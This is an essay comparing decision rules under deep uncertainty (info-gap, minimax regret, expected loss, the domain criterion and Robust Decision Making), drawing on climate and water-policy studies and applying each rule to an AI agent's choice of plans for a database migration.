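Ben-Haim designed info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich objects that the most robust choice depends on that estimate. In his example, an investor divides a budget between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset, which meets the requirement for every pair of values within a distance of 7.2 from the estimate. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, which withstands errors of up to 14.1. An investor who can't trust either pair of estimates has no good reason to prefer either portfolio. Sniedovich concludes that if the estimate is good enough to build on, the uncertainty is not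 severe.

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis is not confined to a small region, because it uses a whole family of sets that usually grows without limit. He agrees that changing the best estimate usually changes the decision, but denies that the method assumes the estimate is correct, since it measures how wrong the estimate can be. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) renewed the criticism, and Ben-Haim's 2012 article came directly after it in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. He adds there that confidence is justified only near the estimate when robustness is low, but over a wide range when it is high. The analyst must still judge how much robustness is enough.

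The reply works for plans A, B and C. The expected losses of plans A and B rise steadily with the probability of a corrupt backup, so if either plan fails at one probability, it also fails at every higher one, and the agent misses nothing by ignoring those higher probabilities.

It does not work for plan D, the recovery firm, which loses 1 hour if the backup is corrupt and 60 otherwise. With a requirement of 12 hours, plan D has no robustness because it fails at the estimated 2% probability of a corrupt backup. Yet it meets the requirement if that probability is between 81% and the maximum of 92%, a range of about 11 percentage points, while plans A and B each meet it only below about 9%. If the 2% is a guess, info-gap gives no good reason to favour plans A and B. If it comes from a record of similar backups, setting plan D aside is sensible. I think Sniedovich is right about guesses, but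 info-gap can be useful for the many estimates that are better than guesses yet not reliable enough to use as exact probabilities.

When Jim Hall and a co-author, Harvey, applied info-gap to flood management, they explicitly assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) objects that Ben-Haim's account contains no such assumption, and that the assumption conflicts with his claim to do without likelihoods. That is a fair point about the theory, but an agent would do well to adopt and state the assumption when it is true.

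The agent also has to decide what counts as a large error. In a 2010 policy brief quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, researchers at the London School of Economics call this choice ad hoc and suggest that much of the art lies in making it well. In the migration, the agent might trust its probabilities but suspect that every loss under plans A and B is larger than it estimated by the same fraction, h. Plan A's expected loss would then be 5.4 × (1 + h) hours and plan B's 9.16 × (1 + h) hours. Plan A would be more robust than plan B at every requirement above 5.4 hours, and the reversal at 12 hours would disappear.

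### Sniedovich's objection that info-gap is maximin

Ben-Haim presented info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich answers that it is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. His proof turns the calculation into a game in which the agent chooses a plan and a value of h, and an opponent then picks any value from the set of size h. The agent scores h if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't.

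With a requirement of 20 hours, an agent that names plan B and an h of 0.258 is guaranteed to score 0.258. If it names a larger h, the opponent can make the plan miss the requirement, and the agent scores nothing. With plan A, it can guarantee at most 0.149. The agent that maximises its guaranteed score therefore picks the most robust plan, and the same construction works for any info-gap problem. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the *radius of stability*, a well-established measure of how far conditions can change before a system fails.

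Ben-Haim replies that worst-case reasoning and info-gap can choose differently from the same information. Suppose the agent knows that the probability of a corrupt backup is at most 20%. At that limit, the expected loss is 23.0 hours for plan A and 16.7 for plan B, so worst-case reasoning favours plan B. But if the user requires an expected loss of at most 10 hours, neither plan can guarantee it. Info-gap selects plan A because it meets the requirement up to a probability of 6.7%, while plan B meets it only up to 4.0%. He accepts that an observer could always describe this as a worst-case choice by supposing that the agent had a smaller limit in mind, but points out that the agent itself cannot adopt whatever limit would make the result acceptable.

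Both arguments are correct, but they concern different games. Sniedovich's opponent tries to minimize the agent's score h, while the opponent in the ordinary worst-case rule tries to maximize the hours lost. The proof undermines the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it does not show that the worst-case rule would choose the same plans.

Ben-Haim's example also shows a weakness in his rule. If the probability really is 20%, choosing plan A loses the user an extra 6.3 hours on average. Info-gap ignores this because both plans miss the requirement, and it treats missing by one hour the same as missing by fifty. That makes sense for a hard deadline, but not for a user who would be somewhat unhappy with 17 hours and much more unhappy with 23.

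The best practical argument for info-gap over the worst-case rule is that it doesn't require the agent to specify a worst case. Ben-Haim recommends worst-case analysis when the analyst can set a meaningful limit on what could happen. Without one, the analyst has to draw a line between extreme possibilities and negligible ones, and the choice of plan may depend on where that line falls. An info-gap calculation can show how far each plan can be trusted without drawing that line. The migration shows little of this advantage because the uncertain quantity is a probability, which has an obvious upper limit. The advantage is greater when the uncertain quantity is a loss, which often has no such limit.

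### Counting the scenarios in which a plan is good enough

Some satisficing rules don't need a central estimate. Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, measures the share of all possible conditions in which a plan meets the requirement. McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain in *Robustness Metrics* that analysts often simplify this to the fraction of listed scenarios in which the plan is acceptable. They leave info-gap out of their comparison because they consider it local and therefore unsuited to deep uncertainty. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

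To apply the criterion to the migration, the agent compares each loss in the table with the requirement. If the user can accept 15 hours, plan A is good enough in one scenario, plan B in two and plan C in none, so the agent selects plan B. If the user can accept 40 hours, plan C is good enough in all three scenarios and the other plans in two. At 30 hours, plans A and B tie, since both fail only when the backup is corrupt. Plan A's failure would be twice as bad as plan B's, but the criterion doesn't account for this. Ties are common with so few scenarios.

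The requirement determines how cautious the domain criterion is. Sniedovich's 2007 paper includes a puzzle about sealed envelopes that shows this. One envelope contains $201 or $202, and another contains $2 or one of five sums above $100,000. The worst-case rule selects the first envelope. The domain criterion also selects it if the chooser needs $200, because it is certain to contain enough. If the chooser needs $1,000, the domain criterion selects the second envelope, which contains enough in five of the six listed cases.

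Counting scenarios gives each the same weight, although the migration agent thinks S1 is 45 times as likely as S3. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. With a requirement of 20 hours, plans A and B are acceptable in two of the three scenarios and plan D in one. If the agent lists three kinds of backup corruption separately, plan D is acceptable in three of five scenarios and A and B still in only two, so the rule selects D.

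Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this worry as a general challenge to robust satisficing. A measure of how many possibilities a plan can handle looks like a probability, which people supposedly lack under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest this challenge may be answerable. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" in each scenario when a rule could consider how good each result is. Their proposed defence draws on approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Each scenario resembles a voter who approves every plan that meets the requirement, and the plan with the most approvals wins.

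The analogy helps explain why the rule might be attractive when scenarios have no agreed weights. But an agent makes up the scenarios that serve as voters. It could give one side more votes by describing the same problem in several ways, so it should at least merge scenarios that affect the plans in the same way.

### Robust Decision Making

*Robust Decision Making* (RDM), developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, puts less emphasis on the final choice and more on improving the set of options. It aims to improve decisions without first needing better predictions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as a way to stress-test strategies over many possible futures, then identify the scenarios that matter and strategies that can adapt to them.

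Mogensen and Thorstad explain the procedure through a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert, which asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, or both. The study began by simulating an economy in which many different energy users made decisions that affected one another over time. An agent planning the migration would also need something to test its plans on, ideally a sandbox containing a synthetic copy of the database. A language model could simulate the results instead, but less reliably.

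The next step is to generate futures. Robalino and Lempert fixed the quantities they knew well, such as the level of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, and gave the others plausible ranges. There were too many combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the whole range. The agent could draw a few hundred combinations, varying the number of undocumented dependencies, the share of the backup that is unreadable and the time the user takes to reply.

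The agent then runs every plan in every future and records the losses. Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, but an agent whose user has stated a requirement could instead mark the runs whose losses exceed it. If the agent uses regret, the set of sampled plans can again distort the scores.

Analysts then use algorithms to search for a short description of the conditions under which each plan fails, such as "the backup is unreadable and the user is away". Robalino and Lempert narrowed their model to the five quantities that mattered most for the decision. They found that combining taxes with subsidies could work better than a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies offered significant increasing returns to scale or users could learn about them by adopting them. In the migration table, with a requirement of 45 hours, plans A and B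 fail only when the backup is corrupt.

The agent now knows what to fix and can draft a plan E, in which it spends an hour testing the backup, then goes ahead with plan A if the backup is sound and otherwise stops and asks the user. If the test is reliable, plan E loses 3 hours in S1, 21 in S2 and 41 in S3, for an expected loss of 5.2 hours, which is lower than plan A's. By the same info-gap calculation as before, it is also at least as robust as plans A, B and C at every requirement. Minimax regret also selects plan E from these four plans. The worst-case rule, under which the test has no value, still selects plan C.

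The agent should then look for futures in which the new plan does badly. Robalino and Lempert's procedure includes this search because their analysis used only part of the full range of possibilities. Futures that contradict the recommendations can lead to new plans and another round of testing. For plan E, an obvious candidate is a corrupt backup that passes the test, which causes a loss of 101 hours. If the test misses 10% of corrupt backups, plan E's average loss in S3 rises from 41 to 47 hours, so the agent might look for a better test, such as restoring the backup on a spare machine.

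RDM uses probabilities only after this work. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. An agent can give the user the same kind of information. If only plans A and B were available, for example, the user would only have to judge whether the probability of a corrupt backup was above or below 8.7%.

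An agent cannot rely on RDM alone to make the final choice. Lempert and colleagues write that it "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. An agent working with a user can present those trade-offs, but one working alone still needs a decision rule. The stress tests also cover only the futures the agent generates, and a language model that overlooks a danger when drafting plans may overlook it again when imagining futures.

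## What policy studies found when they compared the rules

Researchers in environmental policy have applied several decision rules to the same problem to see whether the recommendations differ. Most of this work concerns *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the relevant model, probabilities or values. The choice of rule sometimes changed the recommended policy and sometimes made almost no difference, and there is a reasonably good explanation of when each happens. The studies are much weaker evidence about which rule is best, because nearly all of them score policies in a computer model.

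### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated pollution flowing into a lake. Too much pollution triggers eutrophication, in which nutrients feed so much algae that the water turns murky and loses oxygen. The change can be sudden and irreversible, and nobody knows how much pollution sets it off.

One study of a lake compared maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three approaches to robust decision-making. The first robust approach gives up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second looks for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three identified similar strategies as the most robust, so the planner's definition of robustness made little difference for this lake.

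Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the one with the highest expected utility if the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. The database migration shows why the options matter, since minimax regret can select a compromise only if the agent has drafted one. If the agent had drafted only plan A (migrate in place) and plan C (stop and ask), minimax regret would select plan C, with a largest regret of 38 hours. With plan B, the staged copy, also available, it selects plan B, and the largest regret falls to 10 hours.

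According to *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock used another lake model in 2003 to show that people who maximise expected utility can cause a lake to collapse periodically if they are uncertain about its threshold. Poor estimates of the threshold may be as much to blame as the rule.

### How much a cautious climate policy costs

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) asked how quickly the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions if warming might shut down a major system of Atlantic currents. They added the possible shutdown to DICE, a simple and widely used model for weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from climate change.

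Four factors were uncertain: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much a shutdown of the currents would cost, and whether they are sensitive to warming at all. Combining eleven values for each of the first three with two for the last gave 2,662 equally likely scenarios.

McInerney and colleagues compared expected utility with two more cautious rules. One maximises a weighted average:

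score = β × expected utility + (1 − β) × average utility in the worst 1% of scenarios

The weight β, between 0 and 1, represents the decision-maker's confidence in the probabilities. The other rule maximises expected utility among the policies that keep the average of the worst 1% above a chosen minimum.

Using the single worst scenario was impractical because the estimates for warming and shutdown costs have long tails. A larger sample of scenarios usually contains a worse extreme, so the worst case does not converge as the sample grows, whereas the average of the worst 1% does. An agent that samples scenarios has the same problem, because under the strict worst-case rule its choice of plan may depend on when it stops sampling.

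The rules led to quite different policies, especially later in the century. Maximising expected utility led to emissions cuts of about 15% in 2015, rising to 40% in 2100. With β at zero, so that only the worst 1% counted, the cuts started at just over 20% and reached about 80% in 2100.

McInerney and colleagues rescaled utility so that 0 was the worst result of making no cuts and 100 the best. Moving from the expected-utility policy to the most cautious one lowered expected utility by at most about three points and raised the average of the worst 1% by more than ten. Most of the loss in expected utility came at the cautious end of the range, where the worst cases improved only slightly. Policies in the middle gave up much less expected utility for each point gained in the worst cases.

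The two cautious rules produced nearly the same range of policies. For example, a β of 0.8 gave almost the same cuts as a suitably chosen minimum. A user who finds it hard to express confidence as a number could therefore state a minimum instead. In the migration, where the worst 1% of outcomes all involve a corrupt backup, the weighted average selects plan A when β is above 0.93, plan B when it is between 0.24 and 0.93, and plan C when it is below 0.24.

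They also calculated the value of learning in 2075 whether the Atlantic currents are sensitive to warming. This news hardly changed the policy of a decision-maker who maximised expected utility, or of one who counted only the worst 1% of outcomes. For the second, the worst outcomes were those in which the climate responds most strongly to carbon dioxide, and deep emissions cuts helped in those cases whatever the currents did. The news noticeably changed the policy of a decision-maker between these two extremes, for whom it was worth about 20% of the world's economic output in 2005.

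*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) used a version of the same model to compare info-gap robustness with Robust Decision Making, which stress-tests plans over many futures. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations, although they differ in the order of analysis and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

Sniedovich criticised a draft of the study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. The draft compared only four strategies in 2,662 scenarios, so the researchers could easily have checked every strategy in every scenario. He saw no reason to measure robustness outwards from a best estimate when the whole range was available. This is a good objection, and it applies to any agent that already has a complete loss table. He also objected to the draft's claim that neither method strictly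 ranks the options, because info-gap does rank them once the user sets a requirement.

### Cases where the rule changed the choice

Other comparisons found larger differences, and McPhail and colleagues summarise several in their review of robustness measures. In 2015, Herman and colleagues compared two measures of regret and two "good enough" measures for planning water systems. They found that the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan ranked best, although the two regret measures tended to agree. In 2016, Roach and colleagues found that even two "good enough" rules, info-gap robustness and Starr's domain criterion, could lead to very different trade-offs.

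*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni, 2015) compared expected utility, the worst-case rule and maxmin expected utility, which uses the worst probability distribution in a set. It ranked policies with different limits on total carbon emissions, using uncertainties about costs, warming and damage from the UN climate panel's reports. The decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount factor, which sets how much future welfare counts relative to present welfare and which economists have debated for decades.

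Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) applied five rules to managing Lake Como in Italy: the worst-case rule, the best-case rule, Hurwicz's mixture of the two, minimax regret and a plain average. They concluded that planners who use a rule that doesn't match their preferences may underestimate how well the system can perform.

### Three steps in every rule

McPhail and colleagues explain these differences by dividing each rule into three steps, which together turn a plan's row of losses into a single number:

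1. Transform the losses. The rule may leave them unchanged, convert them to regrets, or mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Select scenarios. The rule may use all of them, only the worst, only the best, or some other subset.
3. Summarise the selected values, for example by taking their average or measuring how much they vary. If there is only one value, this step does nothing.

For the migration, six of the rules work as follows. The best-case rule, also called maximax, selects the plan with the smallest possible loss.

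| Rule | Transform | Scenarios used | Summary | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | none | worst | none | C |
| Best-case rule | none | best | none | A |
| Hurwicz's rule, equal weights | none | best and worst | weighted average | B |
| Equal-weight average | none | all | average | B |
| Minimax regret | regret | worst | none | B |
| Domain criterion, 15-hour requirement | acceptable or not | all | share acceptable | B |

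The equal-weight average, which treats every scenario as equally likely, scores plan A at 40.7 hours, plan B at 23.3 and plan C at 40, so it selects plan B. Expected loss with the agent's own probabilities selects plan A, because the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that everything is as documented. None of the eleven measures in the review uses estimated probabilities, so the review's results for averages may not apply to an agent that has them.

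The steps also help a user pick a rule. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city's water supply. If the main concern is that the city must not run out of water, the planner should mark each result as acceptable or unacceptable. A planner who worries about building expensive plants that the city turns out not to need should use regret. The planner then chooses scenarios, and the worse a failure would be, the more attention extreme scenarios deserve.

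### When two rules agree

According to McPhail and colleagues, two rules will nearly always put a pair of plans in the same order if the rules' three steps are similar and one plan consistently beats the other across the scenarios that the rules use. If only one of these conditions holds, agreement can be anything from low to high. If neither does, the rules will often disagree.

Minimax regret, for example, should usually agree with a version that uses the 90th percentile of a plan's regrets instead of the maximum, because both convert losses to regrets and use one bad scenario. The best-case and worst-case rules also resemble each other in the first and third steps, but they use opposite ends of the range, so they agree only if the same plans do well at both ends.

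McPhail and colleagues write that when one plan is better than another in every scenario, every rule will rank the pair in the same way. This is true of the rules in the table, except that the domain criterion may produce a tie. It is not true of measures that consider only the spread of a plan's results, because a plan that always loses 500 hours has no spread and would rank above a plan whose losses vary but are always smaller.

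Whether the rules agree therefore depends on the plans being compared as well as on the rules. Plan A beats plan B if the documentation is right and loses to it otherwise, so the rules can rank them differently. All of them would rank plan B above the hastier staged copy, which is worse in every scenario.

### Measured agreement in Adelaide, at Lake Como and on the Rhine

McPhail and colleagues tested their account on three water problems, using ten of the eleven measures. One problem was in Southern Adelaide, Australia, which needs more water as demand grows and the climate changes. They compared 72 plans for building desalination plants, stormwater schemes and rainwater tanks, and scored each plan in 125 scenarios by its reliability, the share of years in which supply meets demand.

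Operators at Lake Como store snowmelt for summer irrigation, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the shore. This case had 19 water-release policies and 28 climate scenarios, with separate scores for avoiding floods and meeting irrigation demand. The Rhine case used a hypothetical river called the Waas, which resembles a Dutch stretch of the Rhine. It had 11 long-term flood-protection plans and 3,000 scenarios, with separate scores for flood damage and casualties.

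For each problem, they took every pair of plans and checked whether two rules ranked the pair in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs, and two opposite rankings on none. The percentages of pairs on which the rules agreed include:

| Rules compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Rhine damage | Rhine casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
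| Minimax regret and equal-weight average | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst-case rule and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Worst-case rule and equal-weight average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Worst-case rule and best-case rule | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |
| Minimax regret and peakedness | 11 | 50 | 23 | 40 | 51 |

Minimax regret and the equal-weight average agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case. Outside Adelaide, the worst-case rule agreed with both of them about as often. This is more agreement than one might expect from the theoretical arguments between the rules' supporters. On the Rhine, even the best-case and worst-case rules mostly agreed, presumably because the same plans did better in nearly every scenario.

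In Adelaide, many of the plans had a reliability of 0% in the worst scenario, so the worst-case rule ranked them as equal. A tie under one rule counts as a disagreement if the other rule separates the two plans. The worst-case rule's low figures therefore come mainly from ties, and only partly from preferring different plans.

Most of the other low figures involve rules that summarise results in an unusual way. Peakedness measures the shape of a plan's distribution of results, regardless of whether the results are good. The "undesirable deviations" measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of scenarios. For irrigation at Lake Como, this measure ranked the policies in nearly the opposite order to minimax regret.

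McPhail and colleagues attribute the reversal to climate change, which makes the lake harder to fill by reducing snowfall and harms some policies much more than others, depending on the scenario. A policy that usually does well can do far worse than usual in a bad scenario. In the migration, the undesirable-deviations measure would select plan C because its loss is 40 hours in every scenario, and would still select it if the loss were 400 hours in every scenario.

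Across all the pairs of rules, the summary step had the most influence on agreement. Two rules usually agreed if they summarised results in the same way and usually disagreed if they didn't.

Two rules can order most pairs of plans the same way and still select different plans. An agent only needs to know which plan is best, and the best few plans are often the hardest to separate. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement still leaves about 130 pairs in a different order. In the migration, the worst-case rule and minimax regret agree on two of the three pairs, since both rank plan A last, but they select different plans. The choice of rule matters little if the rules disagree only about plans that perform almost equally well, but the percentages don't show whether that was the case.

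The figures also leave out some of the rules that matter most to an agent, including info-gap robustness and the domain criterion, and the averages give every scenario the same weight. That weighting makes a large difference in the migration. Minimax regret ranks the three plans in the same order as the equal-weight average, but it agrees with expected loss under the agent's probabilities on only one of the three pairs of plans.

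### Regret across 100 climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied regret to a much wider range of climate models in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). They combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. This gave 100 versions of the future. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each version, then tested each path in all 100 versions.

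Minimax regret selected a path that cuts net emissions to zero by 2050. Peak warming on this path averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on which version was true. Over all combinations of paths and versions, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C. The path with the lowest average regret was nearly identical until 2050, when it also reached zero net emissions. It then delayed net removal of carbon dioxide for several decades, while the minimax-regret path began it quickly.

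Cutting emissions too little caused much more regret than cutting them too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path for a given version led to about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets came from versions in which warming keeps slowing economic growth, an effect experts still dispute. The result therefore depends heavily on whether those versions should be included, just as two extreme scenarios determined the result in the British electricity study.

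Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the highest average welfare over the 100 versions, treating them as equally likely. It reached zero emissions almost thirty years later. They conclude that moving from expected outcomes to aversion to regret favours faster cuts, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the slower path was not one of the 100 candidate paths. Within a fixed set of paths, average regret gives the same ranking as average welfare, so the candidate with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare.

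Expected welfare would therefore also have selected the fast path from the same menu. The thirty-year gap between the fast and slower paths must come from the difference in menus or from how the researchers calculated the slower path, not from aversion to regret. If they had added the slower path as a 101st option, it should have had the lowest average regret, but minimax regret would have selected it only if its largest regret was also the lowest. The study does show that, on a fixed menu, minimax regret and an equal-weight average can lead to almost the same decisions for decades, which fits the results from Adelaide, Lake Como and the Rhine.

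Caution can favour faster or slower emission cuts, depending on what is uncertain. In a model described in KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), aversion to uncertainty about warming or its damage increased the recommended cuts, but aversion to uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions reduced them. Similarly, if an agent is unsure whether the backup is sound, caution favours stopping to ask the user, but it may favour going ahead if the agent is unsure how long the user will take to answer.

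### Whether any rule proved better

None of these studies establishes that one rule is better than the others, partly because the policy each rule selects does best in the model by that rule's own standard, whether that is expected utility or the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. McInerney and colleagues state that they take no position on which rule a decision-maker should use. Their trade-off curve shows how much expected utility is lost at each degree of caution, and they leave the decision-maker to judge whether the loss is acceptable.

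The other difficulty is that the results come from models. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, point out that a modelling experiment is not an observation of the real world, and that its result may come from an assumption or a software bug. Researchers who later compared energy models' projections with events found large differences. For example, solar panels and batteries repeatedly improved in cost and performance faster than expected.

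Elder and colleagues also explain why a list of scenarios is likely to miss something important. Suppose a system has 250 independent, normally distributed uncertain quantities. Each has only about a 0.3% chance of falling more than three standard deviations from its average, but the chance that at least one does is about even. A study that varies four quantities, as the Atlantic currents study did, cannot cover surprises in the others.

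They advise using models to find explanations that people can test in other ways, instead of relying on the projections. Some of the findings about decision rules meet this standard. The worst-case rule cannot separate plans that all fail in the worst scenario, and a strict worst case depends on how many scenarios the planner samples. Readers can accept both findings without trusting the Adelaide model. These explanations are likely to apply to an agent's decisions, but a figure such as 95% agreement may be specific to one set of plans and scenarios.

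### From public policy to an agent's choices

Planners rarely choose a climate policy or a desalination plant, and they often cannot reverse the decision. An agent may choose between plans hundreds of times a day. If those decisions are independent and no single loss ends the run, the losses average out, so the argument for minimising expected loss is stronger than for a planner who decides once. A study that favours robust climate policies is therefore weak evidence that an agent should use a robust rule for editing files. It is more relevant to an agent that is about to change a company's only live database.

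The agent also has much less time for each decision. Testing four strategies in 2,662 scenarios takes 10,648 simulations, which is manageable with a simple climate model but slow if each simulation is a call to a language model. With three plans and three scenarios, the agent estimates only nine losses, but any extreme scenario then makes up a much larger share of the scenarios tested.

A more serious difference is where the scenarios come from. Rennels and colleagues took theirs from published projections and damage estimates, which other researchers had reviewed and could dispute. An agent usually writes its own, often with the same language model that drafted the plans, and nobody checks them before it acts. It may leave out the danger that matters, or include a far-fetched one that determines the worst case. Equal weighting is also harder to justify for scenarios the agent made up than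 for a range experts designed to cover the possibilities.

Another difference is that the plans in the Adelaide, Lake Como and Rhine cases came from optimisation programs that had already discarded clearly inferior options. A language model's drafts may include several poor plans, which almost every rule will rank last. The rules would then agree on how to order a high share of pairs of plans, even if they disagreed about which plan to carry out.

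Agents have an advantage over policymakers because they quickly find out how their decisions turn out. Climate planners will wait decades to learn whether a cautious policy was worth its cost. A company whose agents migrate a thousand databases could assign the agents different rules at random and, within months, compare the hours lost. It would need the random assignment because each migration shows the loss only for the plan the agent carried out. The results might still miss very rare disasters.

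Until such records exist, an agent can at least check whether the choice of rule matters for its decision. Once it has filled in a loss table, applying several rules takes almost no extra work. If they all lead to the same plan, the agent can carry it out. Otherwise, it can look for the scenario responsible for the difference and try to find out whether that scenario is true. In the migration, this is the corrupt backup. If a test shows that the backup is corrupt, plan C is best under every rule. If the backup is sound, plan B beats plan C in both remaining scenarios, so the agent only has to choose between plans A and B, which then differ by at most 8 hours.

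## What each rule requires of the loss estimates

The rules use the estimates in a loss table in different ways. The worst-case rule compares plans B and C by their worst outcomes, so we need to know only that losing 50 hours is worse than losing 40. To compare the plans by expected loss, we also need to know how much worse it is and how likely each loss is.

| Rule | What the losses must show | Probabilities | What else the agent needs |
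|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Which of two outcomes is worse, even across scenarios | None | Every plan's worst scenario |
| Minimax regret | How much worse one plan is than another, in a unit that means the same in every scenario | None | The best achievable loss in each scenario |
| Expected loss | The same differences | One for each scenario | Nothing |
| Info-gap robustness | Total losses, to compare with the requirement | Only if the requirement is an expected loss | A best estimate, a measure of distance from it, and a requirement |

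Manski uses a medical example to explain why many choices need magnitudes as well as rankings. A doctor can monitor a patient at risk of an illness or treat the patient aggressively straight away. Treatment may prevent the illness but can have side effects, so the better choice depends on the relative size of the two harms. The worst-case rule depends only on which harm is worse, so it gives the same choice whether the difference is slight or enormous.

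### How a change of scale affects the choice

Converting losses from hours to minutes, or to dollars at a fixed price per hour, doesn't change which plan the agent chooses under any of the rules, as long as it also converts the info-gap requirement. Other changes of scale can change the choice, and they are hard to avoid when a language model rates outcomes instead of measuring them. If a model scores damage from 1 to 20, nobody knows whether the step from 18 to 19 represents as much harm as the step from 2 to 3.

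The next table shows which migration plan each rule selects on different scales. Squaring the hours gives long delays more weight, so 100 hours counts as 25 times as bad as 20 instead of five times. Taking logarithms gives them less weight, so going from 50 hours to 100 counts the same as going from 1 to 2. In the last column, a hidden dependency causes an extra 60 hours of delay under every plan.

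| Rule | Hours | Hours squared | Logarithm of hours | 60 hours added in S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | C | C | C | B |
| Minimax regret | B | B | A | B |
| Expected loss | A | B | A | A |
| Info-gap, 20-hour requirement | B | B | A | B |

Squaring the losses or taking their logarithms keeps them in the same order, so the plan with the smallest worst-case loss stays the same. Each of the other rules selects a different plan after one of these transformations.

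The added 60 hours change only the worst-case choice. They raise plan C's worst loss to 100 hours and plan B's to 72, so the rule selects plan B. Regret and expected loss compare plans within a scenario, so hours lost under every plan cancel out. An agent using the worst-case rule therefore has to count all of the user's losses, including those no plan can prevent. An info-gap agent does too. With a requirement of 40 hours, for example, plan C would no longer be acceptable, because its expected loss would rise to 44.8 hours.

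The rules also respond differently to a single doubtful entry. Suppose plan A's loss with a corrupt backup could be anywhere from 60 to 300 hours. Throughout that range, the worst-case rule selects plan C and minimax regret selects plan B. Expected loss switches from plan A to plan B at 288 hours, and info-gap with a 20-hour requirement makes the same switch at about 62. Manski criticises analysts who base exact predictions on unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude", and defends reporting bounds instead. An agent that reported the range from 60 to 300 hours could also tell the user which rules' choices depend on where the loss falls within it.

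Even a correct ranking can be hard to get from a language model. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models which of two tasks would take them longer. When a task's apparent complexity was misleading, GPT-5, a model from 2025, was right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An agent that ranks outcomes by how complicated they sound could choose the wrong plan under the worst-case rule.

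### When a scenario is missing

Suppose the agent has a language model simulate eight possible futures and judges all three plans in the same eight. If the model generates each scenario with the right probability, the chance that none of the eight includes a corrupt backup is 0.98⁸, or 85%.

If everything is as documented in all eight futures, which happens 43% of the time, the worst-case rule selects plan A because its largest observed loss is 2 hours. If a hidden dependency appears but a corrupt backup doesn't, which happens 42% of the time, the rule selects plan B. It selects plan C only in the remaining 15% of runs. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

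| Rule | Choice from the full table | Selects A | Selects B | Selects C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | C | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Minimax regret | B | 43% | 57% | almost never |
| Lowest average loss | A | 85% | 15% | almost never |

Missing scenarios affect the worst-case rule most. It selects a different plan than it would with the full table in 85% of runs, compared with 43% for minimax regret and 15% for the average.

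The average does well here partly because of the numbers in this example. If plan A lost 1,000 hours with a corrupt backup, plan B would have the lowest expected loss, but the agent would still select plan A in 85% of runs. The expected-loss rule is just as vulnerable as the worst-case rule when one rare scenario accounts for most of the expected loss.

Larger samples reduce the chance of missing a rare event, but only slowly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ appears on average once in 1/μ runs, so a corrupt backup with a probability of 2% appears about once in 50 futures. But a sample of 50 futures still misses it 36% of the time. The agent needs 149 futures to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 2,995 for an event with a probability of 0.1%.

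Sampling eight futures separately for each plan makes the problem worse. The worst-case rule then selects plan C in only 2% of runs, because plan C looks best only if a corrupt backup appears in both plan A's sample and plan B's.

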